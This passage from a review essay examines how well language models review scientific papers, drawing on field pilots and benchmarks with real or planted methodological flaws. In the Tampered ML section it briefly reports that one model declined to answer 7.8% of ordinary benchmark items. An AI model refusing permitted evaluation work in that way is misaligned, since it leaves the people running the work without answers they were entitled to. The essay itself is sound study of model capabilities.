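The instructions to reviewers matter too. rapidPeer asks for comprehensive comments that help the author revise, and tells reviewers not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington contrast this with journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on page three so they can stop reading.

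Looking for a fatal flaw is a large part of judging whether a paper's methods are sound, though. An expert who noticed the shuffled recordings might tell a journal editor that the diagnosis claim had no support. In a review for rapidPeer, the same expert might suggest splitting the data by person and then move on to the figures, which would take the same knowledge but give the flaw much less weight. Comprehensive reviewing also suits a model, which can comment on every table as carefully as on the first page.

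The design partly addresses this, because in the matched condition Claude and the human reviewers had the same instructions and were trying to do the same job. "Methods" and "weaknesses" were among the areas in which the AI reviews won. But nobody had a list of the papers' real flaws, so the study doesn't show how often either side missed a serious one. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether following the AI's advice led to better papers. Turner thinks the results strongly support using AI reviews to help authors, but points out that they don't cover peer review's other job, helping editors decide what to publish.

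### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI's 2026 conference tried AI reviewing on live submissions, and the reviews fed into decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each paper sent for full review got one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

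OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in stages. It looked in turn at:

- the story: the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim
- the presentation
- the evaluations: comparisons, datasets, measures and statistics
- correctness: equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables
- significance: how the paper relates to published work.

It could run code while checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web while checking significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

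Authors and committee members could say how far they agreed with statements about a review, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses and compared average ratings for AI and human reviews on nine criteria. The AI reviews did better on six. These are their five largest advantages, followed by the three criteria on which they did worse:

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
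|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Useful suggestions for presentation | +0.54 |
| Useful suggestions for research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |
| Made technical errors | −0.22 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews found more technical errors but also made more technical errors of their own. Both are likely if the AI reviews simply made more technical claims. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

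These numbers call for caution because respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from an AI. Committee members also supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews but only 35% of the ratings of human reviews, and authors supplied the rest. If committee members gave every review one point more than authors did, the AI reviews would come out 0.37 ahead even if both groups thought the two kinds equally good. If committee members were stricter, the mix would instead understate the AI's advantage. Biswas and colleagues compared ratings within each group and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more than committee members did, so the mix of raters probably doesn't explain the whole preference.

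The survey didn't ask about knowledge of the field, but 320 people wrote usable comments. Their most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance badly. Another of the top five complaints was that its reviews showed a shallow understanding of the research area and gave feedback that didn't suit it. One author, who was otherwise impressed, said the reviews lacked the insight that comes from long immersion in a subfield. These people rated the AI highly for spotting technical errors, so they weren't complaining that it lacked any knowledge of methods.

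### Papers with errors put in

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted flaws. They had GPT-5.4 edit the source files of 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 meeting to introduce errors, one at a time, in each of the five categories the system checks. This produced 783 altered papers. The full system and a plain model with a single prompt each reviewed all of them. A model judge then decided whether each review had identified the error and could point to a passage that showed it. Two people checked 40 of the judge's decisions and agreed that 39 were right.

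| Type of error | Altered papers | Plain model found | Full system found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The evaluations row is the relevant one for methods. Its errors included a missing comparison, a missing measure and a misinterpretation of the data. Noticing a missing comparison can take domain expertise, but the 75% figure combines all three kinds of error, and a misinterpretation is often visible from the paper alone.

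The evaluations stage alone found 67% of these errors, against 52% for the plain model. It ran before the system had searched the web, so papers found online can't explain the improvement. It had a narrower task, notes from the earlier stages and the ability to run code. So a plain model could find a good part of what it misses if someone organised the work differently, which counts against the view that it lacks the knowledge.

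For significance errors, by contrast, detection fell at the last step. The stage that looked for them found 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so it omitted some errors the system had already found.

Two people independently inspected 35 of the planted errors. They agreed that 22 were real errors that a reviewer should report and that nine were too minor to mention, and they split on the other four. For evaluations, they agreed on five out of eight. A system can therefore lose credit for sensibly ignoring a trivial change. The benchmark also counts only the planted errors a system finds, so making many false complaints wouldn't lower its score. Biswas and colleagues didn't give the altered papers to human reviewers. The results show that a well-organised AI reviewer finds many more errors than a plain model, but not that it does as well as an expert.

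### Two journals, two answers

Two 2026 studies compared AI and human reviews of medical journal manuscripts, and King and Worthington note that the results conflict. Rajakumar and colleagues used 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. *AI as a peer reviewer*, by Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them and rejected the other half.

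| | *BMJ Open* | Cardiology journal |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 119 | 40 |
| AI reviewer | ChatGPT | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini |
| What the study compared | The points that reviews raised | Two editors' scores for seven qualities, and agreement with the journal's decision |
| Result | Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points | AI reviews scored higher on most qualities and agreed with the decision about as often |

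*Just Ask the Model*, a study of how models evaluate research, adds that the *BMJ Open* comparison found that AI reviews focused less on interpretation and originality.

In the study by Zancanaro and colleagues, two investigators reworded all 118 reviews, 41 by AI and 77 by people, into a single format, removing headings and lists that might identify the AI reviews. Two editors who didn't know where the reviews came from then scored them from 0 to 2 on each of seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. The study reports that the AI did significantly better on five qualities, but by the same threshold its figures also show a significant difference on a sixth, understanding of the manuscript. Politeness was the only quality without a significant difference.

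The quality closest to methodological judgment is precision, which in this study means how specific and accurate a critique is, not the share of criticisms that are valid. The AI reviews averaged 1.90 and the human reviews 1.44, one of the largest gaps. Human scores also varied much more overall, so some poor human reviews may account for much of the AI's lead over the average reviewer.

The AI's agreement with editorial decisions is weaker evidence. Its recommendation matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts, while the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of the 32 manuscripts that had one. Zancanaro and colleagues call the AI "non-inferior", but with so few papers, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI being 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better. The AI reviewers also used a "deep research" mode that searches the web, and all 40 manuscripts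 have since been published. A model that found the published version could have learned which journal accepted it, and the study describes no step to prevent this. Editorial decisions are also a doubtful measure of a paper's worth. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Matsubara, 2026), a letter responding to the study, describes a manuscript that one journal rejected and a higher-ranked one accepted after only minor formatting changes.

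Differences between models could explain why the results differed between the two journals, since a newer model would probably write more detailed reviews. This is hard to check because Zancanaro and colleagues don't say which versions they used, and King and Worthington identify the *BMJ Open* reviewer only as ChatGPT. The prompt and web search may also have mattered. The cardiology prompt specifically covered methodology, data integrity and clinical relevance, and web search gave the models access to literature that a chatbot without it might not have recalled.

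But the two studies would probably disagree somewhat even with the same model and prompt, because they measured different things. Suppose a model asks for a clearer account of missing data, a sensitivity analysis and a larger sample in every review. Each request may be specific, polite and correct, so an editor scoring the reviews one at a time could give each one nearly full marks. A list of the points across 119 reviews would show that they are mostly the same. The model may know enough to write a good review of each paper and still have less to say than the experts about what is unusual in it. Scoring the cardiology reviews for variety, or having editors score the *BMJ Open* reviews one by one, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the different measures.

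## Do models find flaws that are known to be there?

Papers with documented or planted errors make it possible to test how well models criticise methods. Models should find a good share of the serious flaws if they review as well as experts, and miss most of them if they lack the necessary knowledge.

### Mistakes that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from errors that authors had acknowledged. They drew the errors from a collection of preprints withdrawn by their authors and from PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published work. They kept only papers from 2024 onwards, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, and only errors that a reader could find in the paper itself. This left 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 errors, of which 32 led to a retraction and 59 to a published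 correction.

Each model received a paper's full text and figures and listed every error it could find, with its location. A model got credit for an error only if it gave the right location and a model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed that it had described the known error. Son and colleagues ran each model eight times. The table shows average results for five of the ten models; the last column is the share of errors that a model found at least once in four runs.

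| Model | Recall | Precision | Found in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 37 are wrong equations or proofs, 27 are reused or manipulated images, and 18 are mismatches between the text, tables and figures. Only four concern statistics, and only two concern experimental set-up, such as a missing control. A high or low score on SPOT therefore doesn't show whether a model can judge an experimental design.

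In four runs, o3 found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images but fewer than 5% of the faulty equations. Missing a duplicated image is a failure of visual perception, which more knowledge of cell biology would not fix.

Lack of field knowledge does seem to matter in two case studies. Son and colleagues asked a mathematician and a materials scientist to each review o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments on a withdrawn paper in their field. In the mathematics paper, both models objected only to the one section that the real mistake didn't affect. o3 rejected a correct use of a theorem that rarely appears online in that context. In the materials paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other was for the final mixture. The paper didn't show the calculation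 that connects the two, but a chemist would probably have worked it out.

In these case studies, the specialists confirmed only one of the unlisted errors that the models reported, a wrong unit. By contrast, in the ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, most AI criticisms that no human had raised were correct. But those ratings covered newer models and criticisms of every kind, while SPOT tested older models on finding outright errors.

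Another test on withdrawn papers gave much higher scores. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used 245 preprints whose authors had explained what was wrong with them. A model could name up to five problems per paper, and it succeeded if two model judges agreed that one of them was exactly the problem the authors had described. o3 succeeded on 48% of the papers, while the same version found 21% of the errors in SPOT.

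Some of the difference comes from SPOT's images. o3's recall was 35% on the 48 SPOT errors that a reader can find from the text alone. Zhang and Abernethy also didn't require an exact location for each error, and the papers they tested go back as far as 2007, so o3 may have trained on some of them.

The choice of judge mattered as much as the choice of model. o3 would have scored 80% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge and 50% with itself as the only judge. In one case, a model flagged an equation without a number, and Gemini accepted this as a match, judging it "extremely likely" to be the equation 13 that the authors had mentioned.

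Precision also changed with the scoring rules. Son and colleagues counted every reported error that wasn't on the list as false, which gave o3 a precision of 6%. Zhang and Abernethy had the judges decide whether each reported problem was real, and o3's precision was 30%.

### A shuffled split in a real paper

We can learn little about experiments from either collection. About half of Zhang and Abernethy's papers are in mathematics and more than a quarter are in physics, so most of their errors are presumably in proofs and derivations. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) looked at a single flawed experiment, which closely resembles the invented Parkinson's study.

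In 2021, Liu and Szirányi described a program that recognises body gestures so that a rescue drone can respond to people on the ground. They filmed six people, trained the program on 90% of the data, tested it on the other 10%, and reported about 99% accuracy. Varga thinks they split the data by video frame, which would put all six people in both sets and cause the same kind of leakage.

Varga gave the paper to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, without mentioning any earlier criticism of it. All six concluded that the training and test data weren't independent. They also pointed to warning signs in the results, such as accuracy on the test data that rose along with accuracy on the training data. So models can apply the rule about independent samples to a particular experiment, even when the authors give no hint that they broke it.

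However, the prompt made this much easier than reviewing. The models were told to examine how the authors had evaluated their program, including its learning curves and its table of correct and mistaken classifications, and to decide whether the results were free from data leakage. The hard part for a reviewer is often thinking to ask about leakage at all. The agreement between the six models is also less impressive because they were all asked the same leading question.

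Varga's test has other limits. Varga infers the leakage from the paper's description and results, and its authors have not confirmed it. The models may have seen earlier criticism of the paper in training. Varga also didn't show them a similar study with a proper split, so they might have reported leakage there too.

### Errors that models wrote

Because well-documented design flaws are scarce, most teams plant errors, usually by having a language model write them. *Tampered ML* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks of this kind from SPOT, with its real errors. One advantage, according to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), is that a system can't find a planted error by searching the web. (It might still find the original paper and notice the difference.)

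In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) started with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed the main claims of every paper and then rewrote one or more passages to undermine a claim. Each error had to be a conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings and that a reader could detect from the text.

The two models then filtered out the easy errors. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors and judged about four-fifths of them too easy. Some of the rest couldn't be inserted into the paper correctly. A fresh copy of GPT-5, told that someone had broken a claim, then searched for the remaining 1,358. It found 726, which Xi and colleagues discarded. Gemini's errors went through the same steps. This left 713 altered copies of papers, each with one error. Three researchers checked 58 of the errors and judged all but one valid.

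The models in the test returned up to ten passages from each altered paper, with the most serious error first. GPT-5's first passage was right for 9% of the papers, one of its first three was right for 19%, and one in its full list was right for 39%. Counting full lists, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 35% and the other three models scored between 20% and 23%. These gaps are partly due to list length, since GPT-5 usually returned nine passages and Gemini four. Counting only the first three passages, all five models scored between 13% and 19%.

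The benchmark includes only errors that a model wrote and then failed to find, so the 39% doesn't mean that GPT-5 overlooks three in five flaws in ordinary papers. As you'd expect from that selection, GPT-5 did worse on its own errors (31%) than on Gemini's (44%). The scoring was generous in one respect, because a model got credit for quoting the right passage even if it gave the wrong reason.

The filter removed errors that models caught readily. When Xi and colleagues read a selection of these, they found trivial mathematics, direct contradictions, obviously infeasible methods and violations of well-known principles of the field. Models can evidently detect violations of some textbook principles of machine learning. Of the 713 errors that stayed, 361 concern a paper's assumptions and only 19 its reported results. The low scores therefore mostly measure how well models detect faulty reasoning,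 since the easiest errors of calculation and consistency had already been removed.

Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a less demanding procedure in *PaperAudit-Bench*. They had models plant 10 to 20 errors at a time in 220 papers from three machine-learning conferences, then removed errors that were implausible or incorrectly planted, but kept those that were easy to find. On a subset of 46 papers, in which eight different models had planted errors, GPT-5 found 51% of the errors in a single read. It found 72% of the errors it had written itself but only 37% of those written by GLM-4.6. This 35-point difference is larger than the gap between many of the models tested.

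Tu and colleagues also report results by type of error. On another subset, they tried a more thorough search, in which a system plans separate checks, assigns each to a specialised agent and can look things up. The table shows two pairings of a model that wrote the errors and a model that searched for them.

| Type of error | GPT-5 searching for GPT-5's errors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searching for o4-mini's errors |
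|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental protocol | 86% | 47% |
| Faulty logic in the method | 89% | 61% |
| Manipulated evidence | 78% | 49% |
| Distorted claim | 62% | 45% |
| All types | 81% | 57% |

Flawed protocols were among the easier errors to detect in the first pairing and among the harder ones in the second. Distorted claims were hard to detect in both, perhaps because a reader has to compare a confident claim in one part of a paper with modest evidence in another. These results don't suggest that models are generally worse at judging experimental design than at other things, and the type of error may matter less than who wrote the error.

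### Wrong signs and flawed experiments

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) draws the clearest distinction between errors of calculation and errors of design. Most of its papers also come from outside machine learning, and the eight areas it covers include genomics, econometrics and experimental particle physics. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed those that looked like typos or weren't really errors. The team checked 40 of the rest by hand and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors, and five ambiguous.

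They tested the strongest models on 24 papers, three from each area. In one condition, a model reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt. In another, it worked inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system that goes through a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. To get credit, a model had to quote the altered passage and explain the error correctly, which is a stricter rule than the one in FLAWS. GPT-5.5 did best in both conditions:

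| Kind of error | Examples | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Reversed cause and effect, misinterpreted results | 67% | 85% |
| Claim | False statement about theory or data | 67% | 83% |
| Reasoning | Circular argument, missing case in a proof | 60% | 70% |
| Surface mathematics | Flipped sign, changed subscript | 46% | 47% |
| All | | 60% | 72% |

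In OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 did best on experimental errors and worst on surface mathematics, the opposite of what a model that could only proofread would do. The 95% intervals are 77% to 92% for experimental errors and 34% to 61% for surface mathematics, so the difference is too large to be chance.

That doesn't mean experiments are easier to judge than arithmetic. A flipped sign is one symbol among thousands, and finding it can require redoing a derivation. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models with reasoning turned off, which probably hurt them most at finding such errors. Altered figures were also overrepresented among the errors that failed the hand check or were ambiguous, so GPT-5.5 may have been right to ignore some of them.

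Finding the experimental errors mainly requires general knowledge of methods. Recognising that a correlation doesn't show which of two things caused the other takes no special training in genomics. None of the examples that Nguyen and colleagues give depends on what specialists in a subfield accept. The high score is good evidence that a 2026 model can find design flaws, and so evidence against the view that models can't criticise methods, but it is little evidence that the model knows a field's norms.

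As in the AAAI pilot, dividing up the work helped. GPT-5.5 found 18 percentage points more of the experimental errors when it read the paper in passages, although its knowledge was the same in both conditions. Combining the errors that six different models found in OpenAIReview raised the share found to 83%.

A drawback of all these benchmarks is that a model wrote the errors. Nguyen and colleagues concede that such errors may tend to be ones that language models notice easily, and that a test built from them could overstate how well a model would find the errors that matter most to experts.

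For *SciReview*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, domain experts inserted a few natural-looking conceptual errors into research texts written by experts and explained why each was wrong. The rules excluded errors that a reader could identify by looking up a fact or that made the text incoherent. The team then used several leading models to sort the errors by difficulty.

GPT-5.4 found 62% of these errors on average, which a model with no grasp of the subjects probably couldn't have done. But its score fell to 10% under a second rule, where one false positive disqualifies a whole attempt. It apparently found so many errors partly by raising many objections, some of them wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule, and the experts rated its reviews the best overall.

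### One hundred errors in psychology

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. Psychology is a useful choice because the papers report experiments and surveys, where judging methods mostly means judging design, measurement and analysis. Litvak drew up a list of 62 types of error, partly from existing checklists, then created the errors with help from Claude. The types included misused statistics, measures that don't capture what they should, unjustified causal conclusions and findings that generalise too far.

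The models found so many of the errors in the first set that the test couldn't distinguish between models. Litvak made the next sets harder, mainly by deleting text as well as changing it. In one paper, the deleted passage described a statistical transformation needed for a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies). In another, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

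Litvak ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A model judge compared each system's comments with the list of errors. The last column here is the number of comments per error caught.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
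| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Apart from the top two, the systems rank in the same order by errors caught as by comments made. A system that makes more comments has more chances to catch a planted error, so the gap between 30 and 71 isn't purely due to knowledge or ability. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but caught seven fewer errors, and it also made 83 fewer comments. Litvak warns against reading anything into differences of a few errors.

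Litvak didn't check whether the comments that matched no planted error were sound. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper with high reasoning and 70 without, and an author would have to sort through all of them.

Litvak points out that the best score, 71%, is very close to the 71.6% that Nguyen and colleagues found. The similarity is reassuring only in a general way, because the papers come from different fields, the errors come from different procedures, and one figure is for a plain model while the other is for a system built around it. Both studies used GPT-5.5, though. Litvak ran it and Opus 4.8, the newest models in any of these tests, in June 2026. Stronger models have come out since then and would probably find more errors.

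Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the improvement came from combining different systems. (On SPOT, by contrast, o3 found many more errors in four runs than in one.) Adding Refine.ink to the best single model helped more than adding any other system. Refine.ink's ability to judge methods varied by type of problem. It was among the best at finding problems with design, statistics and consistency, but among the weakest on causal inference, generalisation and incomplete reporting.

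Seven errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. This is very unlikely to be bad luck. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning missed 29% of the errors, GPT-5.5 without reasoning 34%, and so on down to Reviewer3, which missed 70%. If each system missed errors independently of the others, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would be

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015,

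or about one in 6,500. Among 100 errors, one would expect the systems to find every one. Some of these systems are close relatives, and some errors are harder than others, so nobody should expect full independence. Still, seven shared misses, all of the same kind, point to a common weakness.

Litvak spot-checked the errors and went over them several times, but didn't read all ten papers in detail or check all 100 errors by hand. A few may not be real flaws, and a system would have been right to pass over those. Litvak also sampled evenly across types of error, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. If omissions are common, these scores are too high.

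### Missing sentences

The seven errors that no system caught include the removal of the open-science statements from one of the psychology papers. The original said whether the researchers had preregistered the study (published their plans before collecting data) and that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly have asked about the missing statements, but the study didn't test human reviewers.

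Omissions are hard to see because they leave nothing to check. If someone changes the number of patients in the Parkinson's study, the table no longer agrees with the abstract. If someone writes that the team shuffled the recordings, a reviewer can object to that sentence. But if the team had written only that they trained the program on 320 recordings and tested it on 80, the statement would be true, and the reviewer would have to think to ask whether recordings from the same person were in both the training and test sets.

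Benchmarks usually test for errors that can be located in the text. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, describes its targets as objective, localisable defects. Deleted content can't be located in this way. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models saw a document both before and after parts were removed, and were still bad at identifying what was missing. A reviewer sees only the shortened version, and has to work out what is missing from knowledge of what such a paper should contain.

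The knowledge a reviewer needs depends on the omission. Asking how the authors split the recordings takes general knowledge of methods, while noticing that the transformation is missing from the meta-analysis takes knowledge of that specific technique. Preregistration is closer to a field norm, since many psychologists now expect papers to mention it but reviewers in some other fields wouldn't notice its absence. The particle physics paper in the study by Kim and colleagues also left out details, and the specialist thought the AI reviewer was wrong to criticize it for that. Because the same omission can be a flaw in one field and normal in another, judging omissions probably depends more on domain expertise than judging most planted errors does.

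Tu and colleagues created errors by replacing one piece of text with another, which may be why their results on missing disclosures look different from Litvak's. GPT-5 found 61% of the "ethical omission" errors it had written, the type that covers missing disclosures, on a single read and 89% with the more thorough search. In what appears to be their example of this type, an acknowledgement thanking Google for the use of its chips is replaced by a statement that all experiments ran on single-GPU systems. The replacement gives a reader a new and slightly odd sentence to question, which Litvak's deletions don't.

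The seven misses may have a cause other than lack of knowledge. Every paper leaves out many details, and a reviewer who mentioned them all would be useless. Nguyen and colleagues made OpenAIReview available to the public and examined the 283 comments that users had voted down. A model judge classified 43 of them as requests for detail that the paper could reasonably leave out, and another 49 as trivial. A system that keeps its list short to avoid comments like these may also leave out the question about preregistration.

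Litvak's results fit either explanation. Researchers could help distinguish the two by asking each system directly whether the paper says it reports every measure. A system that answered correctly and explained why that matters would have had the knowledge but failed to use it.

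## Is the failure missing knowledge or poor weighing?

A model that approves the Parkinson's study despite its shuffled recordings may never have learned that the same people shouldn't appear in both the training and the test data. Or it may have learned the rule and detected the shuffle, but approved the study anyway because the team described the split clearly and many other papers split their data the same way. A benchmark would count both as misses. Teaching the model more about methods would help in the first case but do little in the second, where the model gives the rule too little weight.

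Most tests with planted flaws can't distinguish missing knowledge from poor weighing, because a review that doesn't mention a flaw doesn't show whether the model noticed it. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues came closer in *Tampered ML* by giving models two versions of a study design, identical except for one flaw, and asking which was sounder. Because the versions differ so little, the suspicious passage is easy to find, and the model mainly has to judge whether it matters.

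### Making the pairs

The team started from machine-learning papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had selected for talks or other special attention between 2024 and 2026. Of these, 981 supplied pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 chose an experiment that the paper's argument depends on and listed its details, such as the data, procedure, controls and measures. The model had to mark anything the paper left out as unspecified rather than guess. The list was then turned into a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long, that presented the experiment as not yet run.

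To make the flawed version, Opus 4.6 planned a single flaw and then edited the proposal to include it. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words.

Models then checked each pair. The original had to match the paper. The edited detail had to depart from the paper, not just describe another of its experiments, and it had to change what a researcher would do. A reader had to be able to see the flaw without looking up the paper, and the wording couldn't reveal which version was flawed. A pair that failed a check got one repair, and the team discarded it if it failed again. The team then removed pairs that were easy for some models, which left 1,858.

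The flaws fall into eight kinds. These examples apply them to the invented Parkinson's study and don't come from the benchmark:

| Kind of flaw | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | One hospital records all the patients and another records all the healthy volunteers |
| Blocked mechanism | The program has a step for removing noise, but the team tests it only on clean recordings |
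| Measurement mismatch | The claim is about diagnosis, but the team measures how well the program ranks known patients by severity |
| Unfair comparison | The team tunes its own program for weeks and runs a rival program on its default settings |
| Degenerate comparison | The team compares two versions of the program that do the same calculation at the chosen settings |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The team relies on a statistical guarantee for independent samples, with ten recordings per person |
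| Circular evaluation | The program's own diagnoses help decide who counts as a patient |
| Data leakage | Recordings of the same people appear in the training and test data |

Confounded comparisons make up about a fifth of the benchmark, and data leakage makes up less than 3%. The shuffled split is therefore a rare kind of flaw in the benchmark, though it is common in published work.

### Are the flaws real?

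Because a model planned the flaws and models checked them, the team also had 92 people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. Each reviewer first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original. The team then revealed the planted flaw, and the reviewer decided whether it was real and serious enough to make the design clearly worse.

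They judged 166 of the 210 pairs valid, or 79%. But the team had deliberately sent them many pairs that the best models got wrong, and those turned out to be the doubtful ones:

| How many of three strong models were right | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 52 |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 38 |

Weighting each row by its size in the benchmark gives

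(290 × 52/79 + 229 × 32/43 + 376 × 44/47 + 963 × 38/41) / 1,858 ≈ 0.86

so about 86% of the pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the method but thought the new version was defensible, or that its effect depended on details the proposal didn't give. A model that preferred the "flawed" design in such a pair hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

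The reviewers first preferred the flawed design in 73 of the 210 pairs, and after reading the explanation they accepted the flaw as valid in 46 of those. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating these first choices as a human score, because the pairs were unusually hard and the first choice was mainly a way to get people to read both designs. Some reviewers may also have deferred to the explanation. Still, people with the relevant training evidently passed over flaws they could recognise when someone pointed them out.

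### Right in one order only

Each model judged every pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second. Per-order accuracy is the share of these judgments that were right. Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs the model got right both times. Random guessing would give 50% per-order accuracy and 25% both-orders accuracy.

Together, the two figures show how often a model changed its mind. A pair that the model gets right both times adds a full point to per-order accuracy, and a pair it gets right once adds half a point. So

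share right in one order only = 2 × (per-order accuracy − both-orders accuracy)

Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of its individual judgments. It was right both times on about 43% of the pairs, right once on 46% (2 × (66 − 43)) and wrong both times on 11%.

Opus 4.6 got 871 pairs, nearly half the benchmark, right in one order only. Random guessing would produce a similar share, since it would get 25% of pairs right in both orders, 50% in one order only and 25% in neither. To test whether the model was guessing on these pairs, the team had a newer model, Opus 4.7, read the reasoning behind each correct choice. The reasoning passed only if it named the detail that had changed and correctly explained why the change was harmful. It passed in 801 cases (92%). In the other 70, it named the right detail but gave a different reason.

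So Opus 4.6 could explain what was wrong with a design and still choose that design when the order changed. Those 801 pairs are 43% of the benchmark. If it also understood the flaws in the pairs it got right both times, which the team didn't check, it could explain the flaw in about 86% of all pairs, but it chose reliably in only half as many.

A model's explanation may have come after its decision and played no part in it. When a model was right only once, it was usually because the original design came first. A model that favours the first design still has to justify its choice, and when two designs differ by 20 words, that difference is the only obvious thing to criticise. But a model that didn't know why the edit was harmful could hardly have given the correct explanation nine times out of ten, so the knowledge was available even if the model didn't use it to decide.

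The way the team built the pairs points in the same direction, because Opus 4.6 had planned the flaws itself. It knew enough to think of a change that would ruin the experiment, and then failed to choose consistently against that change. (Inventing a flaw and recognising one are different skills, and Ebadian and colleagues cite work showing that a model can be better at either.)

Newer models answer more consistently when the order of a pair is swapped. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 led the benchmark with both-orders accuracy of about 78% to 79% and per-order accuracy of 86% to 88%, so they were right in just one of the two orders on at most a fifth of the pairs. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its headline score uses Opus 5's answers for those. Counting the refusals as errors lowers that score to 73.5%.

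Some of the remaining errors probably come from bad pairs. Opus 5 failed on 22% of the pairs. The reviewers found that a third of the pairs that all three strong models missed were bad. If the same share applies to all of Opus 5's failures, its real failures would come to about 15% of the benchmark.

### Scoring a design on its own

A reviewer of a real paper doesn't have a sound version to compare it with, so the team had models score the designs in 1,000 of the pairs one at a time, from 0 to 100. Each model scored each design three times and got a pair right if the original had the higher average. A tie counted as half right.

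Opus 5 did best again, but it was right on only 68.8% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6%. Guessing would give 50% on both this measure and per-order accuracy, and every model scored 4 to 19 points lower here than on per-order accuracy. Whether a model solved a pair side by side was only weakly related to whether it scored the same two designs correctly.

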